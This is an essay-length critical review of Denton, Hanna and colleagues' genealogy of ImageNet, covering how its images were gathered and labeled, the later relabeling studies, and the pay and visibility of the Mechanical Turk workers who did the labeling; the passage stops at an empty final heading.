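# "On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets": Denton, Hanna and colleagues' critical history of ImageNet

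## The article, its authors and its method

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that computer scientists at Princeton and Stanford gathered from the web and sorted into about 20,000 categories. They first presented it in 2009, and it helped start the era of deep learning, the approach behind most of today's AI. In September 2021 the journal *Big Data & Society* published *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, a critical history of ImageNet by Denton, Hanna, Amironesei, Smart and Nicole. The five authors studied papers, slides and talks by the researchers credited with creating ImageNet and asked what those researchers had taken for granted.

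Denton, Hanna and colleagues report three findings about ImageNet's creators and the researchers who followed them. These researchers believed that gathering more data was the way to better machines, assumed that what an image shows is plain to anyone who looks at it, and left the people who did the labeling largely out of view. In their discussion, Denton and colleagues group these findings under two "ideological formations", one about data and the other about labor. They use the term for shared systems of belief that shape how people make datasets.

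Earlier critics of training data had mostly looked at its contents, especially at who was missing from it. The usual remedy was to add more pictures of the missing groups. Denton, Hanna and their colleagues grant that this does some good, but they think it does not address how and why a dataset was created, or whose values decided what went into it.

### ImageNet and the contest that made it famous

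ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English that the cognitive psychologist George A. Miller developed in the 1980s. Each WordNet entry, or synset, stands for one concept and holds the words that express it, so "car" and "auto" share a synset. The synsets form a hierarchy in which a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture. Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, took up the project in 2007 after the linguist Christiane Fellbaum told her of an abandoned plan to find one picture for every WordNet concept. Deng, Dong and colleagues announced the dataset in *ImageNet* (2009). They counted around 80,000 noun synsets and proposed to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 images each. At that point they had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets.

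To fill a category, the team entered the category's words into image search engines, then paid people to check the results on Amazon Mechanical Turk. This was a marketplace where anyone could post small tasks and pay workers for each one they finished. Amazon launched it in 2005 (TechSpot, 2026) and closed it on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026).

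Few researchers used ImageNet at first, so in 2010 Li's team started a yearly contest to attract more. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, or ImageNet Challenge, ran until 2017 and used about 1.5 million images in 1,000 categories. Entrants trained a model on one set of images, and the organizers scored its predictions on another. The contest made ImageNet a benchmark, a shared dataset and score that researchers use to compare their models. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues counted more than fifty participating institutions in the first five years.

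The contest's best-known result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network, later called AlexNet. It learned which visual patterns to look for from the images, whereas earlier entrants had designed those patterns by hand. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network, which had 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the contest, its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the test images, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's error rate. Neural networks had already done well in speech recognition, but no earlier success had changed the field as this one did. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) says that AlexNet "kickstarted today's prevailing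 approach to AI".

### The authors and their research program

Four of the five authors worked at Google. The same five wrote *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), an essay on ImageNet for the magazine *Logic*. Its contributor notes describe Alex Hanna as a sociologist and researcher at Google; Denton, Andrew Smart and Hilary Nicole as researchers there; and Razvan Amironesei as a research fellow at the University of San Francisco. Denton published the 2021 article as Emily Denton and now publishes as Remi Denton, the name on Denton's Google Research page and on a 2026 paper listed in the ACL Anthology.

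The essay also disclosed that Hanna and Denton belonged to the Ethical AI team that Timnit Gebru co-led at Google. This is relevant because the article retells a public argument between Gebru and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, with evident sympathy for her side. The article also criticizes an internal Google dataset, so the authors were writing about their own industry and, in some cases, their own employer.

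The article belongs to a larger plan. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, proposed a "genealogy of machine learning data". Morgan Klaus Scheuerman was a sixth author. The program had four questions, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. How do the people who develop datasets describe and justify their decisions? Here the plan was to read datasets and their documentation as texts.
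2. What are the histories of benchmark datasets, and on what circumstances did their creation depend? This called for close study of a handful of influential datasets, including interviews with their creators and with others who had worked on them.
3. How does a benchmark become authoritative, and how does that affect research? The authors wanted to analyze citation patterns and the networks of institutions behind the leading datasets.
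4. What working practices, norms and routines now govern the collection, curation and labeling of data? For this they planned fieldwork in computer science centers such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal.

The 2021 article does the reading that the program called for, and as much of the history as documents allow, but it includes no interviews or fieldwork. It addresses the authority of benchmarks by recounting how ImageNet's success in 2012 changed what researchers wanted from data, without analyzing citations. One article need not carry out a whole program, but the lack of interviews and fieldwork matters here. Denton and colleagues had themselves pointed out in 2020 that the negotiations and assumptions behind a dataset often vanish while people are making it, leaving "no archival record". If they were right, a history written from documents will miss part of what the program set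 out to find.

### Infrastructure, naturalization and genealogy

The authors begin their case for the method by claiming that datasets are infrastructure. They draw on the anthropologist Brian Larkin, who holds that infrastructures differ from other technologies in that they "create the grounds on which other objects operate". A training set fixes the categories into which a model can sort the world. When a dataset becomes a benchmark, a better score on it also comes to count as progress in the field. The workshop paper compares benchmarks to the fruit fly in genetics, which laboratories adopted because it was cheap and easy to handle. Such an organism can come to stand in for processes much more complicated than itself.

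People rarely notice infrastructure while it works. The authors borrow the term "naturalization" from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, two scholars of classification, for the process by which researchers grow used to a dataset, forget that somebody chose its categories, sources and labelers, and come to treat it as a neutral scientific instrument. The authors think machine learning is especially prone to this. Papers that introduce datasets include little detail about how the team collected and labeled the data, and textbooks barely cover the subject. The labelers often live in a different country from the researchers, and reviewers tend to value new algorithms above new datasets.

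All this is plausible, but the authors support it with other people's studies of the field, not with evidence about ImageNet's users. Thin documentation can also explain only part of why people took ImageNet for granted, since the authors themselves praise its creators for being more forthcoming about their process than many colleagues.

To counter forgetting, the authors write a genealogy, a kind of history that the French philosopher Michel Foucault developed from Nietzsche. A genealogist takes a practice or idea that now seems obvious and traces how it arose within particular relations of power, often in ways nobody intended. The genealogist also shows how those relations produced certain kinds of actors and shaped what they could and could not do. For ImageNet, that means asking how the work came to be divided between a "creator", who decides on the categories and gets the credit, and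 an annotator, who confirms or rejects a label. The answer involves people's beliefs, but also the arrival of a crowdwork platform and the demands of academic publishing and funding. The authors therefore treat Li and her collaborators less as individuals with biographies than as "discursive knots", points where assumptions, values and decisions come together and from which other researchers pick them up.

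In 2019 the AI scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, which they called an archeology of datasets. They examined ImageNet's overall taxonomy, then its categories, then its individual pictures, and found, among much else, insulting labels on photographs of people. "On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets" builds on this work but calls it insufficient. Denton, Hanna and colleagues think archeology encourages the hope that we can remove a dataset's bias once we have exposed its hidden assumptions. They want a history that also covers the material conditions under which people made the dataset and the positions those people occupied.

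The description is a little unfair to Crawford and Paglen, who suggest early in their essay that getting computers to describe what they see may "always be a problem", and who think politics runs through every layer of a training set. They do not seem to expect to remove the bias. A better argument for genealogy is that some relevant facts are not in the dataset. For instance, Li's applications for federal money failed, and hiring students to label the images would have cost too much. This helps explain why the team turned to Mechanical Turk, but nobody could learn it from the images. In practice, though, the two approaches are closer than the theory suggests, because much of what the article uncovers is also hidden assumptions.

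The authors also explicitly depart from Foucault. They regard his genealogy as amoral, whereas they intend theirs as an ethics of how datasets are made, with "measurable outcomes". They want it to lead to technical standards for analyzing and building datasets, and they want those standards to be open to challenge. In the workshop paper, they explain that this matters because seeing inside a system does little for people who have no means of changing it. A follower of Foucault might reply that a standard is infrastructure too, and that researchers will stop noticing a checklist as quickly as they stopped noticing a dataset. Keeping standards open to challenge is presumably meant to address this objection, but it is hard to tell whether it would, since the authors do not propose a standard in the article. They identify stages at which a dataset's makers could stop and reflect, from the first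 design to later maintenance, and say that they are not offering a comprehensive solution.

Denton, Hanna and their colleagues write that their primary aim is not to "univocally question the legitimacy of the dataset itself", and they offer any critique as a constructive effort to improve benchmark datasets. The word "univocally" leaves them some room to question ImageNet's legitimacy, and they use it in later passages about the dehumanization of workers, which are much harsher than this statement suggests. Still, they never ask researchers to stop using ImageNet.

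### Fifteen texts

The authors examine fifteen sources using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of texts for the assumptions and power relations in their language. Ten are by or about ImageNet's creators. These are two of Li's papers from before ImageNet, the 2009 announcement, slides from 2010 on crowdsourcing, the Challenge paper, a 2016 paper on learning from uncleaned web images, three recorded talks, and a 2017 news article by the reporter Dave Gershgorn. The other five are by later researchers. Three present new datasets: ShapeNet (three-dimensional models), MusicNet (classical recordings) and JFT-300 (Google's internal collection of 300 million images). The last two are a paper on how children recognize objects and a blog post on natural language processing.

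Li is an author, a speaker or the main subject of all ten sources in the first group. The article's account of beliefs among "dataset creators" therefore relies heavily on how one scientist presented her work over fifteen years. The five later texts broaden the evidence, but mostly for the claim about data, and they add less about labor.

Denton, Hanna and colleagues say they chose ImageNet because it has had an outsized influence on machine learning and because it represents the dominant way of working in computer vision. These reasons are somewhat in tension, since a dataset that changed its field, and whose creators documented it better than most, is an odd choice for a typical case. It may have become typical later as others imitated it, and the authors do show that later datasets were modeled on it.

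None of the fifteen texts is by an annotator. The authors explain that such texts "do not readily exist in the historical record", and that they concentrated on texts that had institutional weight because of machine learning researchers' standing. The gap in the record would not have ruled out interviews of the kind the workshop paper proposed. Concentrating on texts with institutional weight is defensible in a study of dominant beliefs, but it means that the article presents the annotators only as the researchers described them.

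A reading like this can establish quite a lot about assumptions. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search results at around 10 percent and asked workers to "verify" each candidate image. The words "accuracy" and "verify" both presuppose a fact about whether a picture shows the concept, and any reader can check the passages. Comparing texts from different years also helps. Deng and colleagues promised "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world" in 2009, so Li was probably not just speaking with hindsight when she told Gershgorn in 2017 that the idea had been to "map out the entire world of objects". In a separate study of dataset papers in the journal *Visual Communication*, Smits and Wevers (2021) likewise concluded that these papers obscure both the creators' subjective choices and the labor of crowd workers. Their agreement supports the reading, but because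 both teams worked from published texts, it is not much evidence about anything the texts leave out.

Close reading also requires choosing which passages to emphasize. The 2009 ImageNet paper reports that workers disagreed about some images, for example, but the article gives no rule for weighing such passages against those that support its thesis.

The method is weaker on practice, because published instructions show what a team asked for, which may not be what tired or hurried workers did. It is weaker still on motives, because people write conference talks and papers to persuade. The authors' reply is that genealogy is about strategies that can operate apart from anyone's intentions, so they do not need to know what Li privately thought. That is fair, but they do not always limit themselves to strategies. They write, for example, that ImageNet's creators "sought a techno-social configuration"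 in which people would label images fast and cheaply, which is a claim about purpose.

Claims about effects need the most outside support. MusicNet's creators named ImageNet as their inspiration, which is good evidence that it inspired them. Supporting the article's larger claim, that ImageNet changed a whole discipline's relationship to data, would require separating the dataset's influence from other causes, such as the much more powerful computers available by 2012, which Hanna and colleagues mention in their *Logic* essay. The citation study planned in the workshop paper would have helped. To find out what ImageNet's categories do once a model has learned them, researchers have to go beyond reading talks and either examine the images and labels, as Luccioni and Crawford (2024) did when they returned to the categories for people in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, or test the models.

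## How ImageNet's images got their labels

The team that built ImageNet started with labels from WordNet and searched for images to match them. Annotators saw a label and decided whether each search result matched it, so they never had to come up with labels themselves.

### Searching and voting

According to Deng and colleagues, a search engine would return at most about a thousand images per query, so the team needed more queries than a synset's synonyms provided. If a word from the parent synset also appeared in WordNet's definition of the target synset, they ran additional searches with that word added. WordNet's definition of a whippet mentions both "dog" and "greyhound", so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of over 10,000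 candidate images per synset.

Most of the candidate images were wrong. The 2009 paper's figure of 10 percent accuracy for image search came from earlier work on another dataset. In a set of slides from 2010, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li gave a figure of 26 percent for ImageNet's own mammal categories, with a range from 4 percent for walruses to 80 percent for bottlenose dolphins.

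Each annotator saw a batch of candidates with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the images that contained the object. It did not matter if something partly hid the object or if the scene was cluttered. Annotators often disagreed, especially about narrow categories such as "Burmese cat", so the team let the number of votes depend on the category. They took a random sample of each synset's images and had at least ten annotators vote on every one. From those votes they calculated how likely an image was to be good after only a few votes. Deng and colleagues print the results for two categories:

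| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The paper does not give the threshold for accepting an image. If it was 0.9, two yes votes would be enough for "cat", but "Burmese cat" would need three. After two yes votes and one no, the confidence for each category is about the same as after a single yes, so the image needs more votes.

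This is a sensible way to avoid paying for votes on easy images. Deng and colleagues mention no expert or other source of correct answers for the sample, so a confidence of 0.97 that an image is "good" seems to mean a 97% chance that a larger panel of annotators would approve it. If most annotators share a mistaken idea of what a Burmese cat looks like, the table will give high confidence scores to wrong labels.

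The team had a separate group of people check images from 80 synsets at each level of the hierarchy, and they judged 99.7 percent to be correctly labeled. That is impressive, but the synsets were all mammals and vehicles, which usually have a factually correct label. The checkers also did much the same task as the annotators, judging a picture against a label somebody else had already proposed.

### The argument about seeing

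Denton, Hanna and colleagues argue that this procedure depends on a theory of vision in which the visual world is already divided into clear concepts and anyone with working eyes can tell which of them a picture shows. This is why ImageNet's creators could describe labeling as "verification".

The paper finds the same theory in Li's talks. Li pointed out that young children recognize tens of thousands of categories without explicit teaching. Denton and colleagues reply that a child is a convenient model viewer because we imagine that children see without judging or interpreting. Li also showed an audience an undergraduate's description of a photograph seen for a fraction of a second, and got a laugh by saying that the student was "not special". Denton and colleagues take the remark to imply that we all see the same way.

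Denton, Hanna and colleagues compare the result to what Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, called the "god trick", a view that "sees everything from nowhere". They think ImageNet reflects the photo-sharing habits of the late 2000s, the search engines of the time and the judgments of annotators working in a hurry. Citing Nicolas Malevé and a 2020 paper by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, they note that ImageNet associates bikinis with women, trout with fishing trophies and lobsters with dinner.

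Li's talks are weak evidence for all this, because someone can believe that nearly everybody recognizes a dog at a glance without believing that everybody would describe a scene in the same way. The confidence table, which the article does not discuss, is better evidence. Its only inputs were the numbers of yes and no votes, so the procedure treated annotators as interchangeable, whatever Li thought about human vision. A cat breeder's vote counted as much as that of someone who had never heard of the breed.

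The article's claim that the task had an "absence of rules for interpretation" is not very convincing. Li's 2010 slides, one of the article's own fifteen sources, show that the team worried about interpretation. Some workers did not read or understand the definitions, and WordNet's meanings can be surprising. One "keyboard" in WordNet is a holder with hooks for hanging up keys. The team therefore added a quiz on the definition and let workers report that a category was impossible to picture. The article mentions the Wikipedia link but not the quiz. The quiz suggests that the team did not consider meanings self-evident. Deng and colleagues also remarked that whether a concept can be illustrated is "much more complex than one would expect".

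Part of the criticism still holds. A quiz can establish that an annotator knows which kind of keyboard the team means, but it doesn't settle whether a toy keyboard or a drawing of a keyboard counts. Li's slides also assumed a labeling speed of two images per second, which leaves little time to think. When annotators disagreed, Deng and colleagues treated the disagreement as a measure of the category's "semantic difficulty" and collected more votes. Nothing in their paper suggests they checked whether people from different countries, or with different knowledge, answered differently.

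Li and Deng's later slides, *Where have we been?* (2017), offer some evidence against the idea that anyone can do this. They cite a comparison in which a person attempted the Challenge's classification task and got 5.1 percent of the images wrong, with five guesses per image. They list "class unawareness" and "insufficient training data" among the causes of human error, which suggests that people also have to learn ImageNet's categories.

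### The categories for people

The idea that a picture shows its category is least plausible for categories of people. Apart from the slurs, Crawford and Paglen found categories for "debtor" and "snob", and separate ones for "assistant professor" and "associate professor". One photograph labeled "snob" shows a woman asleep in an airplane seat. More votes would not have made this label more reliable, because the picture doesn't show whether she is a snob.

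Crawford and Paglen released a web application, ImageNet Roulette, to let people experience this. When a user uploaded a photograph, the application detected any faces and labeled each one using a neural network trained only on ImageNet's categories for people. The labels were often insulting, as the designers intended. The application showed what a model learns from these categories, but it is not evidence that anyone was using such a model. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognize objects. The Challenge had only three categories for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

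Denton and colleagues write that ImageNet's creators removed about half of the images of people five days after ImageNet Roulette was released. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, also linked the removal to the art project. The creators gave a different account in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a post on ImageNet's website dated September 17. They wrote that they had started the work a year earlier, had blocked downloads of the full dataset since January, and were still preparing to remove the 600,040 images. Crawford and Paglen had themselves noticed pictures of people disappearing in January. Denton and colleagues therefore mistake an announcement for a removal and leave out the year of work before it. The publicity may still have affected the timing of the announcement. Crawford and Paglen were in contact with the creators,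 since they thank one of them, Olga Russakovsky, in their acknowledgments.

Yang and colleagues reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories for people. Twelve graduate students from four countries flagged 1,593 categories that were offensive or might become so if misapplied. Crowdworkers then rated the other 1,239 from 1 to 5 for how easily the words brought an image to mind, and only 158 scored 4 or higher. The team later announced on the ImageNet website that it had removed 2,702 of the categories, which leaves 130.

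For the argument about seeing, the most useful part of Yang and colleagues' paper explains how categories that nobody can picture got through the voting. Annotators lean toward answering yes. Search engines also favor the most distinctive pictures, so a search for "Bahamian" mostly returned people in traditional costume, and annotators could agree about those. The category "ancient" was supposed to contain people who lived in ancient times, but some annotators evidently skipped the definition and approved pictures of ancient artifacts. A network that Yang and colleagues trained on 143 categories for people then recognized this one 89 percent of the time, against 56 percent overall. Annotators can agree because a stereotype is strong, and a model can score well because the resulting pictures look alike, so neither the votes nor the score can show whether a category can be pictured. This evidence,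 from a paper Li co-wrote, supports the article's thesis better than anything in Li's talks.

The pattern extends beyond people. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2025), recreated ImageNet by searching captions rather than selecting images by their appearance. Models trained on the original did much worse on the new version. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to choosing pictures by looking at them, which they say favors stereotypical ones.

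Denton and colleagues give ImageNet's creators too little credit here. They cite the paper by Yang and colleagues among efforts to balance the representation of different groups, and say a "deeper interrogation" of ImageNet's assumptions is still lacking. But Yang and colleagues ask whether a photograph can show that somebody is a philanthropist, which is surely such an interrogation, even if it covers only people. The weak point is their measure. Raters gave "daughter" a perfect 5.0, presumably because they found it easy to imagine one, although a photograph of a woman rarely shows whose daughter she is.

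### Relabeling the Challenge images

Most researchers never used the categories for people. They took from WordNet only the Challenge's flat list of 1,000 names, with one correct name per image. Li and Deng observed in 2017 that "relatively few works" had used WordNet's hierarchy and that most still used about one million of ImageNet's 15 million images.

An annotator had only confirmed that a picture contained a particular object, such as a desk, but a model had to pick the picture's one official label, even if the picture also contained a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all Challenge categories. The organizers allowed five guesses, but that was not always enough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of a dog sitting on a street, where a model could guess three plausible breeds, a mailbox and a street sign, and still be wrong.

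Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, traced many errors to how the ImageNet team had asked for labels. WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the Challenge category also contains tigers and South American wildcats. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the category's training images, it classified 57 percent as tabbies, 24 percent as tigers and only 7 percent as tiger cats. "Tabby" and "tiger" are also Challenge categories, but the annotators saw one name at a time, so they could not choose between them. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but that category filled up with sunglasses, which already had their own category.

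Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the Challenge's validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually compare models. They judge about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images need more than one label, and 3.8 percent show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. These figures don't directly contradict the 99.7 percent figure from 2009, because the validation images were collected later and the relabelers could choose among all the categories.

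The new count isn't final either. Earlier relabeling projects had overlapped on 57 percent of the validation images, but Kisel and colleagues found that the projects agreed completely on only 33 percent of the full validation set.

The work of Volkov and colleagues is perhaps the best available test of the idea that images have self-evident meanings. They trained seven annotators and wrote guidelines based on everything then known about ImageNet's faults, expecting this to be enough. But the annotators kept running into questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun, and the team had to revise its definitions midway. The team first asked for every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so it settled on the objects that stand out on first viewing. Labels were again based on a glance, but this time the team had chosen that convention for a reason. Volkov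 and colleagues also warn that all their annotators have a European background and may misjudge things outside their experience, such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world.

The same project shows a limit of the article's argument. One snake in the validation set was labeled "Saharan horned viper", but the relabelers traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and concluded that it showed a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical. The image had a correct label, but the original annotators lacked the knowledge to find it. The tigers among the tiger cats are also plain mistakes. Denton and colleagues are persuasive about "snob" and "Bahamian", but for much of the Challenge the problem was that the annotators knew too little about animals and had no alternative labels to choose from.

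Models learn these mistakes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes an earlier relabeling in which several models' answers matched the new labels better than the original labels did. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared models on new labels for 625 categories. The score of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 76.4 to 82.4 percent, while EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 90 percent. The new scoring accepts any valid label and counts every answer as correct when an image has none, so a model whose score stayed level must have lost points on other images. On images where the relabelers had replaced the original label with a single different one, GPT-4o was right 38 percent of the time and EVA-02 27 percent. EVA-02 had presumably learned ImageNet's way of naming things, including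 its errors.

The relabelers could see a model's suggestions as they worked, which may have influenced them. When they rechecked difficult images for which GPT-4o's label differed from theirs, they adopted its label or added it to their own about half the time.

### Whether bad labels spoil the benchmark

Although so many labels are wrong, a decade of ImageNet scores seems to have been quite reliable for showing which model was better. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on a new test set built by the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent, according to a later summary in Salaudeen and Hardt's *ImageNot* (2024), but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

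For a much harder test, Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset the same size as the Challenge's training set, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, and made it as different as they could. They chose WordNet nouns that ImageNet does not use. They used a language model to select images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web, by comparing the captions with WordNet's definitions. No annotator looked at the images, so the labels are much noisier than ImageNet's.

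They then took nine well-known model designs, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each one from scratch on the new data. The best reached about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent on ImageNet. But the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and each design's improvement over AlexNet was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that clean labels may not be necessary for measuring progress. They also cite an earlier study by Tsipras and colleagues, who found that ImageNet's design had made its labels a poorer match for the task of recognizing objects, but thought that better scores still reflected real improvement at that task.

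This seriously weakens the claim that ImageNet's errors must have misled the field about which methods work. It matters less to Denton and colleagues, who object mainly to the categories and their effects on the people pictured. A model can deserve to rank first and still label a sleeping passenger a snob. ImageNot still shares some of ImageNet's features, since its categories come from WordNet too and people wrote many of its captions. It also does not show whether researchers working with different data would have invented the same nine designs, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had already succeeded on ImageNet.

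## The people who did the labeling

Mechanical Turk was the ImageNet team's third plan for getting its images checked. In their 2017 slides, Li and Deng told the story under the heading "Three Attempts at Launching".

Li had checked her previous dataset, Caltech 101, largely by herself over a few months, but it had only about 9,000 images. For ImageNet, she first planned to hire dozens of Princeton undergraduates, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on her memoir, *The Worlds I See* (2023). The team gave up on the idea after Deng worked out how long the checking would take. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* describes undergraduates doing some of the labeling before then, but it is unclear from the other accounts whether the idea got far beyond the planning stage.

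Next, the team considered letting software choose the images, with people only correcting its choices. Li and Deng dropped the idea because a dataset made by machines "can only match the best algorithms of the time". A benchmark labeled that way could hardly show that a new model was better than the one that had labeled it.

A graduate student asked Li whether she had heard of Mechanical Turk. Digitopoly's *A review of Fei-Fei Li's book The Worlds I See* (2024) describes him as one of her advisees. In her 2010 slides, Li dated the discovery to the summer of 2008. ImageNet had no images that July, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. Li and Deng put the workforce at 49,000 people from 167 countries.

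### The 19-year sum

Li's 2010 slides set out the calculation that ruled out students:

40,000 synsets × 10,000 images × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

The 19-year figure is for one person working around the clock. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years. Li then divided the total by the number of people working at once on Mechanical Turk, which she estimated at 100 to 1,000. That reduces the time to roughly ten weeks to one week, still with everyone working around the clock.

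Denton and colleagues report the figure as the time it would have taken undergraduates. Li and Deng also applied it to undergraduates in 2017, but in 2010 Li had applied it to graduate students, none of whom, she wrote, "would want to do this project". Li's *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd* (2013) mentioned graduate students again and estimated 20 years and more than $2 million. The 2017 news article among the fifteen texts gives 90 years, but for undergraduates paid $10 an hour to find the images by hand.

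Denton and colleagues are right to emphasize cost, because students were too expensive. It doesn't matter much which students Li had in mind. The calculation shows how much labor the team had to pay for. Two million dollars for 20 years of continuous work comes to a little over $11 an hour, which is close to the wage in the news article. The calculation can't show that students were too slow, because a hundred students would have shortened the job as much as a hundred strangers on the internet.

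### From "anyone can see" to "anyone will do"

Denton and colleagues argue that ImageNet's creators treated the annotators as "a generic human intelligence resource". The creators did not say who the annotators were, which countries most of them came from, or what they were paid. Denton and colleagues call this silence "structural", meaning that the project had no place for annotators as individual contributors. They trace it to the theory of vision they find in Li's talks. If everyone recognizes a dog the same way, it doesn't matter who labels the images, and a team can hire whoever will do it quickly and cheaply.

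The best evidence for this link is in the 19-year calculation, although the article does not use it. Beside the figure of two images per second, Li noted that one eye fixation lasts about 200 milliseconds. She had studied how much people take in at a glance, and here she used the length of a glance to set a labeling rate.

Other evidence fits less well with a belief that all viewers are alike. In 2013, Li compared graduate students with "the crowd". The students were few and expensive, but they could handle complex tasks and did good work. The crowd was large and cheap, suited to simple tasks, and its work was of "mixed quality". Voting let the team use people whose individual answers it did not especially trust.

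The lab was short of money, which is enough to explain why it chose the cheapest labor it could find. The theory of vision may have made the choice seem natural, but I doubt the team would have turned down Mechanical Turk without it.

### Thanks, jokes and "heroes"

According to a transcript on Digitalcast, Li told a TED audience that ImageNet had at its peak been "one of the biggest employers" on Mechanical Turk. At the end of their 2017 slides, Li and Deng thanked 34 people by name and then "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". The article's statement that the workers "are not acknowledged" is therefore too strong, though nobody named them. The thanks also came late. Li began her 2010 slides by calling ImageNet "team work" and crediting ten people and a crowdsourcing partner, Dolores Lab, but not the workers.

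Mechanical Turk kept workers anonymous, so the ImageNet team could hardly have published their 49,000 names. But it could have published what it paid per task, and it presumably had some record of how many workers came from each country, since it was able to count 167 countries.

Li raised the question of exploitation as a joke in her 2010 slides. "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" she asked, beside a cartoon of a weary convict with a ball and chain. She answered with charts by Panos Ipeirotis, a New York University professor who had surveyed the platform's workers. According to Denton and colleagues, the charts showed that most workers had full-time jobs and did this work for extra cash, and that most earned less than $100 a week from it. On one chart, Li marked a typical Stanford graduate student's income for comparison.

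So the creators did say something about who did this kind of work, although the charts covered Mechanical Turk in general and not ImageNet's annotators. The charts are a weak answer to the question about exploitation. Someone who earned a hundred dollars in a week might have worked three hours or thirty, so weekly totals don't show whether the pay was good. The fact that most workers had another job also doesn't help those who didn't.

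Another slide showed ImageNet's logo on a graph of the recovering American economy, with a note that the project had hired more than 25,000 workers in that period. Denton and colleagues take this as a joke too, and they are probably right. The slide with the prisoner is harder to interpret, because people joke about exploitation both when they are uneasy about it and when they don't care, and a slide doesn't preserve the speaker's tone.

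The article attributes both "Godsend" and "heroes" to the creators, but has better evidence for "Godsend". Li and Deng used the heading "A Godsend Emerges" for their third attempt, above a picture of students and "Crowdsourced Labor". Hanna and colleagues' *Logic* essay applies "godsend" to the platform, whereas the article applies it to what the workers offered. In both uses, the word expresses a lab's relief at finding help it could afford.

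Denton and colleagues write that "we have seen" ImageNet's creators describe workers as heroes, and then object that real heroes have names and change the human condition. This part of the argument is weak because they never quote a creator using the word, and it does not appear in the slides from 2010, 2013 or 2017. Li may have said it in a recorded talk. The article's only quotation containing the word comes from the artist Mimi Ọnụọha, who drew crowdworkers' rumpled couches and crowded kitchen tables as scenes of heroism.

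### Hours and pay

In her 2013 slides, Li reported that more than 50,000 workers had looked at over 160 million images and made over 550 million yes-or-no decisions. At the planned two images per second, those decisions would have taken about 76,000 hours, or 38 years of full-time work for one person. The average worker would have made about 11,000 decisions in about an hour and a half.

This is an estimate, because Li assumed the speed for planning purposes. Workers may have gone faster through pages with almost no matching images. But they also had to read definitions, take quizzes and wait for pages to load, so the true total is probably higher. At one image per second, the total would be about 153,000 hours.

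ImageNet ended up with about 14 million images, so by the same figures, the workers looked at more than ten images for each one the team kept. The images they rejected don't appear in the dataset, so most of this work is invisible to someone who browses it.

Nobody outside the project can calculate the workers' hourly wage without knowing how much the team paid them in total. In her memoir, quoted by Understanding AI, Li writes that her lab spent two years "on the knife-edge of our ...", but she is describing the lab's budget, not the workers' pay. If the estimate of 76,000 hours is right, every $100,000 paid to workers comes to about $1.30 an hour. Paying everyone $7.25 an hour, the American federal minimum wage since 2009, would have taken about $550,000. Many of the workers lived in other countries, where the same money might have gone further, but a published total would still let readers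 judge their pay.

The available figure on Mechanical Turk pay comes from a 2016 Pew study, which found that more than half of the workers made less than the federal minimum wage. Krista Pawloski, who worked on the platform for many years, cites it in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. The finding makes low pay for ImageNet's annotators plausible, but the study came several years after they did most of their work and covered many other kinds of tasks.

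### What workers say

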